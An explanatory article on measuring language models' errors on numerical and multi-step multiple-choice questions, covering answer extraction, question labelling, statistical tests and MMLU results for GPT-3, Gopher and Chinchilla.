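# Numerical and multi-step questions in multiple-choice tests of language models: how errors are counted, what causes them, and where a gap remains

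## How multiple-choice tests are scored and errors compared between question types

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Since 2020 researchers have tested these programs on multiple-choice questions, often from exams that people take, such as university papers, medical licensing exams and mock exams for financial analysts. Many models up to 2024 did worse on questions that call for arithmetic or several inferences in a row than on questions that call for a remembered fact. On several exams from 2025 and 2026, models showed no gap between the kinds of question, or a gap in the opposite direction.

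To establish whether an exam shows a gap between question types, a tester has to extract the model's answers, decide which questions are "numerical" or "multi-step", and compare the error counts for each type. These counts would rarely be equal even if the type of question made no difference. A mistake at any of these steps can create a false gap or hide a real one.

### Reading an answer off a model

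An item is a question together with its answer options and its key, the option that the test counts as correct. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publicly ranks models, gives a typical item. The question is how glucose gets into a muscle cell. There are four options, and the key is A, by way of transporter proteins. The item is an example from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test that covers 57 subjects and is used very often in this field.

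Answer keys can be wrong, and some answers are correct only in one country. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 209 Japanese kidney-medicine questions spanning ten years. All four models answered 15 of the questions wrong. Many of those 15 depended on Japanese guidelines or statistics, and errors on such questions are weak evidence about a model's reasoning.

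Models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Testers can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should start, and take the most probable letter as the model's answer. Alternatively, they can let the model write a reply and use another program to find the chosen letter in it.

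Looking up the probabilities of the answer options is quick and always yields an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. Hugging Face gives an example in which the right letter is more probable than the other three, but the most likely token overall is the word "Zygote". A scoring program that compares only the four letters counts this as right, while one that considers every token counts it as wrong. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Its prompts quoted a multiple-choice item and then asked for a forecast, to be picked from five numbers. The most likely next token of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was an answer letter on 118 of 120 prompts and the start of a forecast on none. Software that compares only the five numbers still returns a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way did no better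 than chance.

First-token scoring can also misread ordinary replies. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token scorer counts as A. An early measurement, *My Answer is C* (2024), found that Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token choice and written answer disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU items. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by the written answer and 34.9% when scored by the first token.

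Searching the written text avoids that problem but introduces others. A typical set of rules, from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), looks for phrases such as "The answer is (A)", then for a lone letter in the last sentence, and marks the reply wrong if it finds neither. A hand check of 200 replies found the extraction correct on 98.5%, but a 1.5% extraction error is significant when a strong model misses only a few per cent of items. Calculations are difficult for such rules because the working contains many possible answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three plausible extraction rules to the same set of replies to grade-school word problems, where the answer is a number rather than a letter. The measured accuracy was 90.4%, 87.9% or 54.6%, depending on the rule. The rule that gave 54.6% had been picking up intermediate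 results.

Verma also tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions, changing only how the score was obtained. Letting the model write its answer gave 77.2% with no worked examples in the prompt and 75.2% with five. Comparing letter probabilities gave 75.8% after a plain prompt but 21.1% after a chat-style prompt. The latter is below the 25% expected from random guessing, because the model's answer did not reliably begin with the letter in that format. The effect varies widely by model, as the comparable mismatch between prompt and scoring method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. MMLU scores are therefore hard to compare when the scoring method is not reported.

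Then there is the question of what the model writes before it answers. In a direct answer it gives its option at once, with no written working. In a chain of thought it writes out working first, and every intermediate result becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. Testers used to obtain chains of thought by asking for them. A reasoning model produces long working unasked, because its developers trained it to. (Usage is looser in the medical literature: Kitano and colleagues apply the term to newer models they chose for their reasoning-related features.)

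Scoring by letter probabilities at the start of the reply suits only direct answers, since after a chain of thought the letter may come hundreds of tokens later. This method doesn't let the model write out calculations, and chain of thought helps mainly on mathematical questions. The same model on the same items can therefore show a wide gap between question types when scored this way and a narrow one when it can reason in writing before answering.

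Limits on reply length can also lower scores on numerical questions. Verma gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 word problems under various caps. A 256-token cap cut off 59.2% of the replies, and accuracy was 51.6%. A 1,024-token cap cut off 0.2%, and accuracy was 93.2%. With the model's reasoning mode on, the 256-token cap left no room for an answer, and accuracy fell to 8.4%. Recall questions rarely need such long replies, so a tester who kept a short cap could easily mistake its effect for a weakness in arithmetic.

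### Four ways to label a question

Researchers have sorted items into numerical and non-numerical, or single-step and multi-step, in four ways. The crudest is by subject, which counts every mathematics or physics item as numerical. A slower way is to have people read and label each item. A third is to have a program search for a surface sign, such as an equals sign. The fourth is to count the inferences or operations in the solution, either by judgement or by generating problems with a known number of steps.

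The labels disagree more often than one might expect, as a few invented items show.

| Invented item | Subject | Human reader | Equals sign | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which theorem guarantees that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum? | Mathematics | Recall | No | One |
| A patient weighs 70 kg and needs 5 mg per kg every eight hours. What is the daily dose? | Medicine | Calculation | No | Two |
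| A blood sample has pH = 7.1. Which term describes it? | Medicine | Recall | Yes | One |
| A patient describes a typical set of symptoms. Which treatment comes first? | Medicine | Reasoning, no calculation | No | Two |

If questions are classified by subject, only the theorem question counts as numerical, even though it needs no numbers. Only the blood sample question counts if the test is whether a question contains an equals sign. A reader would pick the dose question as numerical. Counting steps would group the dose question with the treatment question, which involves no quantities.

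Human labelling comes closest to what most people mean by a calculation question, but it depends on the labellers. Kitano and colleagues had two authors independently label every item as recall, interpretation or problem-solving and settle disagreements by discussion, but did not measure how often the two agreed before discussing. Other studies classify questions by their wording. Kaewboonlert, Poontananggul and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models*, defined negatively worded questions as those containing "not", "no", "exclude" or "neither". Anyone can apply this rule exactly, but it also counts questions that merely describe a patient with "no fever". Because these methods group questions differently, one study may find a gap by subject while another finds none by human labelling, and both may be right.

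### Counting errors on one exam

*Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)* (Casals-Farre, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2023 test of ChatGPT, running GPT-4, on the two official mock papers for the UK medical licensing exam. The researchers excluded nine questions with images, which left 191, each with five options. Two assessors separately judged how many steps each question needed, and a third person settled disputes. A multi-step question was one with two or more stages of working, such as deducing the diagnosis and then choosing the treatment. Most of these questions involved no arithmetic. The researchers then asked all 191 questions again without the options.

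| | Single-step (130 items) | Multi-step (61 items) |
|---|---|---|
| With options: right | 117 | 51 |
| With options: wrong | 13 | 10 |
| With options: error rate | 10.0% | 16.4% |
| Without options: right | 95 | 35 |
| Without options: not right | 35 | 26 |
| Without options: error rate | 26.9% | 42.6% |

People often confuse two percentages from this table. The error rate is the number of wrong answers of one type divided by all questions of that type. For multi-step questions, it was 10 of 61, or 16.4%. The share of errors is the number of wrong answers of one type divided by all wrong answers. For multi-step questions, it was 10 of 23, or 43%. Multi-step questions made up only 32% of the exam, so they were over-represented among the errors. But the share depends heavily on the exam's mix of questions. With the same error rates for multi-step and other questions, the multi-step share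 of errors would rise to 62% if half the questions were multi-step and fall to 15% if one in ten were.

When the options are removed, multi-step questions account for 26 of 61 failures, which is again 43%. But the error gap, the difference between the two error rates, grows from 6.4 to 15.7 percentage points. Both error rates rise by about the same factor, so the share barely changes, because it depends only on their ratio and the mix of questions. Tracking the share alone would therefore miss the increase in the gap.

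Most of the medical studies also report a third measure, the odds ratio. The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and the odds ratio is the odds for multi-step questions divided by the odds for single-step ones. With answer options, the odds are 10 to 51 for multi-step questions and 13 to 117 for single-step ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. Without options, the ratio is about 2.0. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio is convenient because regression produces it directly, but it is less intuitive than a gap in percentage points, and when errors are common it overstates the ratio of the error rates.

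A good part of what the second half of the table counts as errors without options is hedging. Casals-Farre and colleagues sorted the replies given without options into accurate, incorrect and indeterminate, the last meaning that the right answer appeared among several alternatives. On questions about managing a patient, 51.2% of replies were accurate, 32.6% indeterminate and only 16.2% incorrect. When the options were listed, the model had to commit to one answer.

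### Could the gap be chance?

The 191 questions are a sample of those the examiners might have set, and another sample would have given different results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to measure this variation in tests of language models. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. It measures how far the proportion would typically vary from one sample of questions to the next. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 times in 100.

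The standard error is 2.6 points for the single-step questions and 4.7 for the multi-step ones, because there are fewer of them. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.4 points. The gap of 6.4 points therefore has an interval from about −4 to +17, so the results are consistent with ChatGPT being slightly better at multi-step questions or much worse. Without answer options, the interval runs from about 1 to 30 points, which just excludes zero but leaves the size of the gap very uncertain.

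A chi-square test compares the number of errors on each question type with the number expected if type made no difference. There were 23 errors on 191 questions, so the expected counts are 15.7 for the 130 single-step questions and 7.3 for the 61 multi-step questions. The actual counts were 13 and 10. The test squares each difference between actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds the results over all four cells (right and wrong answers for each type). The total is 1.60, and a total at least that large would arise by chance about 21 times in 100 (p ≈ 0.21). By convention, researchers call a result significant when this probability is below 5 in 100. Fisher's exact test is safer when some counts are small, because it calculates the probability of every possible table with the same totals instead of using an approximation. It gives p ≈ 0.24. Without answer options,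 the chi-square is 4.71 (p ≈ 0.03) and Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.045.

Casals-Farre and colleagues report different figures, with a chi-square of 2.63 (p = 0.268) with options and 11.14 (p = 0.025) without, almost certainly because they tested a larger table. The p-value for a chi-square depends on the table's degrees of freedom, which equal (rows − 1) × (columns − 1). A two-by-two table has one degree of freedom, so 2.63 would give p ≈ 0.10 and 11.14 would give p ≈ 0.0008. The published p-values instead fit two degrees of freedom with options and four without. Three classes of question would produce these if there were two outcomes with options (accurate and incorrect) and three without (adding indeterminate). Perhaps the assessors had separated two-step questions from longer ones. The paper's tests and the two-by-two tests both find a significant difference without options and no significant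 difference with them, but the paper's p = 0.025 is not a test of the 16-point gap between single-step and multi-step questions.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. A study would need roughly 440 questions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between error rates of 10.0% and 16.4%, and this exam had only 61 multi-step questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a recent comparison of six models on 300 medical questions, found accuracies from 85.7% to 91.7% with no significant difference. A simulation showed that its design could reliably detect only spreads of at least 9.2 points, so the paper treats the result as limited evidence rather than as a finding that the models are equally accurate. Many of the newer exams on which models show "no gap" between calculation and recall have about 300 questions or fewer.

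### Correcting for guesses

A model that picks blindly among k options will be right on 1/k of them. The usual chance correction takes this into account:

corrected accuracy = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing rescales accuracy so that blind guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect paper scores 1. If a model gets 60% on a test with four options per question, its corrected score is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 47%. With ten options, it is (0.60 − 0.10)/0.90, or 56%, because guessing produces fewer correct answers.

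Examiners of human students have long corrected for guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies school and university marking schemes to 31 language models, describes negative marking as one point for a right answer and minus 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options, so that a blind guess scores zero on average. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, uses the same penalty. If a model answers every question, its average score is p − (1 − p)/(k − 1), which simplifies to the formula above.

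The correction for guessing must use each item's actual number of options. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, is supposed to have ten options per question, and Hugging Face's ranking corrected its scores on that assumption until a user, ekurtic, noticed in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand works of art, avoids this problem by applying the formula to each item before averaging. The correction matters for comparing question types whenever one type tends to have fewer options than another. If all items have the same number of options, it multiplies every gap between types by the same factor.

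On the UK exam the factor is 1.25, which widens the gap with options from 6.4 to 8.0 points. That is still about half the gap without options, so blind guessing does not explain the difference. If ChatGPT had repeated every answer it got right without options and guessed blindly at the rest, it would have scored 78% on single-step questions and 66% on multi-step ones, but it scored 90% and 84%. The options must have helped in other ways, by letting the model recognise an answer it had not produced, rule out some of the others, or stop hedging. The formula cannot remove that kind of help, which may be enough to hide arithmetic failures on calculation questions.

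### Two models on the same questions

A chi-square or Fisher test is suitable for comparing error rates on single-step and multi-step questions, because the two groups contain different questions. McNemar's test is better for comparing two models on one exam, because both models answer the same questions. It uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each should be right on about half of these.

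Kitano and colleagues used the test to compare GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Of 209 kidney-medicine questions, GPT-5 alone was right on 44 and GPT-4o alone on 7. If the models were equally accurate, a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p < 0.001). The test can also compare one model under two conditions. On the UK exam, ChatGPT was right on 168 questions with options and 130 without. Casals-Farre and colleagues mention eight that it got right only without options, so it must have got 46 right only with them. That split is also very unlikely to be due to chance. Miller argues for pairing in general because the same questions tend to be easy for different models, so comparing models question by question removes noise without requiring more data. If the two models' scores vary equally from question to question and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance (the square of the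 standard error) of the difference between them.

The more comparisons a study makes, the more of them will look significant by chance. Twenty-one independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about two times in three. *Enhancing medical education with AI*, a radiology study of seven models, had 21 pairs to compare and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next smallest with 0.05/20, and so on until one misses its threshold. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to published MMLU scores of nine models, which make 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction, even though MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Chandrahas had no item-by-item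 results and so could not pair the models' answers. A paired analysis might have found some of those three gaps significant.

The same applies to question types, though it is harder to notice. A study that splits its exam by topic, length, format and number of steps makes many comparisons. If it reports only the one large gap, readers need to know the other results too.

### Repeated answers and related questions

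Language models' replies usually involve some chance, so a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Testers often run an exam several times and average the scores. This is sensible, but ten runs of a 100-question exam still test only 100 different questions.

Miller shows why by splitting the uncertainty of a score in two. One part comes from which questions happen to be in the test, the other from the model's wavering on each question. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the score is

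(variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions reduces it. Pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) usefully reports a separate measure for repeats, the percentage of items on which all three runs agree.

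*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* finds that 66.3% of model responses were correct on questions that most human candidates missed, compared with 87.4% on the others, with a fairly narrow interval around each figure. The intervals should be wider, because the 1,200 responses come from only 240 questions, with five responses to each, and responses to the same question are not independent. The 205 responses on the harder questions come from only 41 questions. The difference between the two figures is still too large to be in doubt.

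Exams often base several questions on one patient or one company's accounts, which raises the same difficulty because a model that misreads the case may miss them all. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating answers to questions from the same case as partly repeating one another. Miller computed both clustered and ordinary standard errors on real results. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one of 0.44. For RACE-H, another reading test, the two differed by only 10%, so the size of the difference cannot be known in advance.

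The uncertainty to report depends on what the tester wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider stock of questions like them. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so repeating the same questions is enough to measure its uncertainty. The claim that multi-step questions are harder for models is about questions in general, so it needs the wider intervals that account for the choice of questions.

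### When difficulty looks like question type

Suppose a model misses 10% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, whether they test recall or calculation. An exam has 100 recall questions, 80 of them easy, and 100 calculation questions, 40 of them easy. The model will miss 14 recall questions and 22 calculation questions. This gap of 8 percentage points arises entirely because more of the calculation questions are hard.

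For *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*, Alfertshofer, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) typed 3,000 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam into ChatGPT 3.5 in May 2023. It answered 57.7% correctly. Each question has a difficulty rating from one to five in the question bank, and accuracy fell as the rating rose, with a rank correlation of −0.285. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) The correlation was nearly the same, −0.290, for difficulty as the bank's human users experienced it. Accuracy was also slightly lower on longer questions, with a correlation of −0.076, which is statistically significant only because there were 3,000 questions.

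ChatGPT scored 27.1% on items that present their options as a table, against 58.2% on standard items. A typical table item asks whether each of three measurements rises, falls or stays the same in a patient in shock, so answering it takes several linked inferences. There were only 48 table items, and the comparison does not adjust for difficulty. When Alfertshofer and colleagues analysed several factors together, they reported effects of specialty (p = 0.001) and of difficulty for human users (p = 0.009), but gave no separate figure for tables. It is therefore unknown how much of the 31-point gap is due to the format.

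The remedy is regression with difficulty as a covariate, that is, as a further factor that the analysis holds constant. For right and wrong answers the usual form is logistic regression:

log(odds of a right answer) = a + b × type + c × difficulty

Type is 1 for a multi-step question and 0 otherwise, and difficulty might be the percentage of students who get the question wrong. A computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the results. Raising e to the power b then gives the odds ratio for multi-step questions compared with single-step questions of equal difficulty. In the invented exam above, this ratio would be 1.

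Kaewboonlert and colleagues tested four chatbots of January 2024 on 282 questions from a Thai medical school. They measured difficulty by the proportion of students who had answered each question correctly. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that proportion, the odds of a right answer rose by a factor of about 1.4 for GPT-3.5 and 1.6 for GPT-4. Just over half the questions described a clinical case, and these can serve as a rough stand-in for multi-step questions. With difficulty, length and wording held constant, the odds ratio for case questions was 0.94 for GPT-3.5, 1.57 for GPT-4 and 0.56 for Google's Bard, and none of these was statistically distinguishable from 1. The intervals are wide (0.63 to 3.93 for GPT-4), so the results don't establish that cases made no difference.

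Regression can also test whether a newer model has closed a gap, which comparing two percentages cannot do. In Kitano and colleagues' set, GPT-4o got 73.1% of the recall questions and 66.7% of the problem-solving questions right, while GPT-5 got 88.9% and 91.1%. The apparent reversal of the gap rests on only 45 problem-solving questions, and GPT-5's advantage did not differ significantly across recall, interpretation and problem-solving (p = 0.334). When the same data were sorted into general knowledge and clinical cases, GPT-5's advantage was significantly larger on the cases (p = 0.007). This regression gave each question its own baseline, called a random intercept, to allow for both models having answered it.

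Adjusting for difficulty is imperfect because the measure nearly always comes from people, and what is hard for people need not be hard for models. On the Polish exam, the two were moderately related, with rank correlations of about 0.35. *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, on orthopaedic exam questions, found no meaningful relation between them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes estimating difficulty from the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels matched those estimates only weakly. One could adjust for difficulty measured from models' results instead, but that is nearly circular, since a question that models fail because of its arithmetic would count as difficult for that reason.

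Adjusting for difficulty has a related problem even when the human measure is good, because extra steps are part of what makes a question hard. If students miss a question because it takes four operations, holding difficulty constant removes part of the effect under study. The raw gap is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with an exam's calculation questions, while the adjusted gap is more useful for finding out whether calculation gives models trouble beyond what it gives people. Few exam studies report both.

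## GPT-3 on a 57-subject test: the weakest subjects were mostly mathematical

By 2020, language models had matched people on several tests of English usage and everyday common sense. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) responded with MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for US graduate-school and medical licensing exams. Each subject has at least 100 test questions. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score about 90%.

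The largest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each prompt named the subject, gave up to five example questions with their correct letters, and ended with a new question and the word "Answer:". The most probable of the four letters counted as GPT-3's answer. The examples contained no working, so GPT-3 had to answer directly even when the question needed several steps. One question gives made-up exchange rates (4 daps = 7 yaps, 5 yaps = 3 baps) and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. A person would convert 42 baps to 70 yaps, then 70 yaps to 40 daps. GPT-3 chose the correct letter without writing out these steps.

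GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall. Three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing gives. The large model's scores ranged from 69% in US Foreign Policy to 26% in College Chemistry. It averaged 50.4% in social science and 36.7% in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), or 34% and 16% after correction for guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, had a similar gap, with 56.6% in social science and 40.2% in STEM.

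Hendrycks and colleagues report that nine of GPT-3's ten lowest-scoring subjects were STEM subjects that emphasise mathematics or calculation. *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced a later family of models, lists approximate GPT-3 scores for each subject, and the ten lowest are in College Chemistry, Moral Scenarios, College Physics, High School Physics, High School Mathematics, Formal Logic, Abstract Algebra, Elementary Mathematics, High School Statistics and Machine Learning. The nine must therefore include Formal Logic, which MMLU places in the humanities.

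### How much a subject average can show

The order of the ten lowest subjects means very little, because their scores lie between about 26% and 31%. Miller's formula gives a score of 26% on 100 questions a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 35%, so College Chemistry may have come last by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that GPT-3 did better in College Mathematics (35.0%) than in Elementary Mathematics (29.9%), the reverse of the order in which people learn them. But College Mathematics has only 100 test questions, so that difference could also be due to chance.

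The broader pattern is much better supported. Even with a generous count of 20 mathematical subjects among the 57, ten subjects drawn at random would include nine or more mathematical ones only about once in 7,000 draws. The 13.7-point gap between STEM and social science is also far too large to be sampling error. The 19 STEM subjects together have at least 1,900 test questions and the 12 social science subjects at least 1,200, so the standard error of the gap is at most 1.8 points.

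Two other explanations for the gap, memorisation and wrong answer keys, do not fit the results. If GPT-3 had memorised recall questions from the web, it should have done best in the subjects whose question text it found most probable, but accuracy and probability were negatively correlated across subjects (−0.56). Some MMLU answer keys are wrong, and a manual check in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found a non-negligible share of faulty questions. But a model that guesses gets 25% whether the keys are right or wrong. Faulty keys mostly lower scores in subjects a model is good at, so they can't explain why GPT-3 scored near 25% in mathematics.

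A more serious difficulty is that a question's subject does not show whether it needs calculation. The sample question for College Chemistry asks which statement about the lanthanide elements is false, which takes no calculation, but the one for College Biology requires calculating the proportion of a population that carries a recessive gene. Outside STEM, Professional Accounting, which MMLU groups with medicine and business under "other", has a sample question on the amount subject to a tax penalty, and Econometrics, a social science, has one on the mean of a time series. GPT-3 would average 36.7% in STEM if it scored 50.4% on recall questions, as it did in social science, and guessed on the 54% of questions that needed calculation. It would also average 36.7% if it scored 36.7% on both kinds. The average cannot distinguish a weakness in calculation from a general weakness in science, which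 is why later researchers split MMLU by whether a question contains an equals sign.

Questions with numerical answers also don't always require calculation. In one of its most confident mistakes, GPT-3 gave 23 as the number of chromosomes in a human body cell, with a probability of 97.5%. The right number is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs, so the model failed either to recall the fact or to read the question correctly.

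Moral Scenarios and Professional Law were also very low, at about 26% and 34.5%, and neither involves arithmetic. A law question typically describes a long scenario, such as a man firing into his neighbour's ceiling and killing a guest, and asks which crime he has committed, which takes several inferences to answer. A moral question describes two actions, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and doing so in the suburbs, and each option gives a pair of verdicts. A model could judge both actions correctly and still choose the wrong pair, so the low score doesn't establish Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that models were poor at predicting human approval and disapproval. They themselves noted that the format of these questions substantially lowered UnifiedQA's score. Difficulty with arithmetic can therefore be only part of the reason for GPT-3's lowest scores.

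### Stating a rule and applying it

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 picked up declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) more readily than procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). Their example is the order of operations in arithmetic, which American schools teach with the acronym PEMDAS. GPT-3 correctly continued the prompt "The order of operations or PEMDAS is" with parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition and subtraction, but it continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3 instead of 4.

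The right answer is 4. Ignoring the parentheses and multiplying first gives 3, so GPT-3 may have broken the rule it had just completed. But this is a single example, and Hendrycks and colleagues offered the explanation as speculation. The list of operations appears in the same words on many web pages, and a model can reproduce it without being able to calculate.

OpenAI's own tests provide much better evidence. When it introduced GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model ten sets of 2,000 random arithmetic problems, with some solved examples in the prompt. These problems require no knowledge of chemistry or law. GPT-3 had to write the exact answer, so it could gain almost nothing by guessing.

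| Type of problem | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8) | 21.3% |

The problems in the last row are the most similar to (1 + 1) × 2, since they also combine two operations. GPT-3 got nearly four in five of them wrong, although the numbers were smaller than those it could add and subtract almost perfectly, so its mistake on (1 + 1) × 2 was typical.

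Memorised sums cannot account for the successes. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers also looked like failed calculations, for instance with a 1 that GPT-3 had not carried. (Later controlled experiments examined why accuracy falls so quickly as numbers get longer.)

GPT-3's arithmetic results also depended on the prompt. On four-digit addition it scored 4.0% with no solved example, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. Model size had a large effect too. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and every other arithmetic task right less than 10% of the time. A reader of these figures in 2020 could reasonably have expected a model larger than GPT-3 to do much better at mathematics.

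### Gopher and the limits of scale

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this expectation in December 2021. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters, the largest of which is Gopher. All six were trained on the same amount of text from the same collection, so differences between them come from size and the computing power that larger models require. Comparing them isolates the effect of scale better than comparing GPT-3 with Gopher, because those two were trained on different text.

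Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks. Gopher's result was more than 25% better in relative terms on just over half of the tasks, and no better on 16. The gains were large in medicine, science, the social sciences and the humanities. They were smaller in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, though the smaller models already did fairly well on common sense, which left less room for improvement.

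On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0%, while the next largest model, which has 7.1 billion parameters, scored 29.5%. Two subjects did not follow this trend. In High School Mathematics, the four models with published scores got 27.0%, 24.8%, 23.0% and 23.7%, from smallest to largest. In Abstract Algebra, Gopher got 25.0% and the 7.1-billion-parameter model got 28.0%. Rae and colleagues wrote that scale "appears to hurt" in these subjects.

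That claim goes further than the scores support. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2025) lists 270 questions in High School Mathematics and 100 in Abstract Algebra. The four high-school scores equal 73, 67, 62 and 64 correct answers, and a model that guessed every time would average 67.5. About 95% of models guessing this way would score between 20% and 30%. The drop in Abstract Algebra is three questions. The scores do show that a very large increase in model size produced no measurable improvement over guessing in either subject.

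The next table gives the scores that *LLaMA* lists for GPT-3 on its ten lowest subjects, alongside those of two later DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on about four times as much text.

| Subject | GPT-3 (2020) | Gopher (2021) | Chinchilla (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
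| College Chemistry | 26.0% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| Moral Scenarios | 26.0% | 40.2% | 36.5% |
| College Physics | 28.0% | 34.3% | 46.1% |
| High School Mathematics | 28.0% | 23.7% | 31.9% |
| High School Physics | 28.0% | 33.8% | 36.4% |
| Formal Logic | 29.0% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| Abstract Algebra | 30.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| Elementary Mathematics | 30.0% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| High School Statistics | 30.5% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
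| Machine Learning | 31.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| All 57 subjects | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |

College Chemistry was GPT-3's worst subject, but Gopher scored 19 points higher on it. Such a gain is plausible for a subject that involves a good deal of recall, though part of it may be because GPT-3 scored unusually low by chance. Scores on High School Mathematics and Abstract Algebra barely changed across all three models. The ten subjects looked alike in 2020 because GPT-3 scored near chance on all of them, and their differences became visible only with better models.

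The error gap between STEM and social science widened as models improved, from 13.7 points for GPT-3 to 24.5 for Gopher and 25.4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. STEM scores rose, but social science scores rose more. A small gap may mean that a model is equally bad at both kinds of question. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, scored at about chance level on both, with 23.8% in STEM and 24.1% in social science.

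Accuracy in mathematical subjects has also remained hard to forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports how well fitted curves predict a model's accuracy in each MMLU subject. R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve accounts for, is 0.40 for College Chemistry, 0.44 for College Physics and 0.52 for Abstract Algebra, but above 0.9 for most verbal subjects. The typical error is 7.6 points in College Chemistry and 1.6 points in Clinical Knowledge.

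### What happened to the forecast

Rae and colleagues concluded that for certain kinds of mathematical and logical problem it was "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". Results from the next models partly supported this. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and tied in two. It did worse in College Mathematics, Econometrics, Formal Logic and Moral Scenarios, though the differences were small (five questions in College Mathematics). Within the PaLM family, however, STEM accuracy rose with size, from 23.8% at 8 billion parameters to 41.9% at 62 billion and 55.6% at 540 billion.

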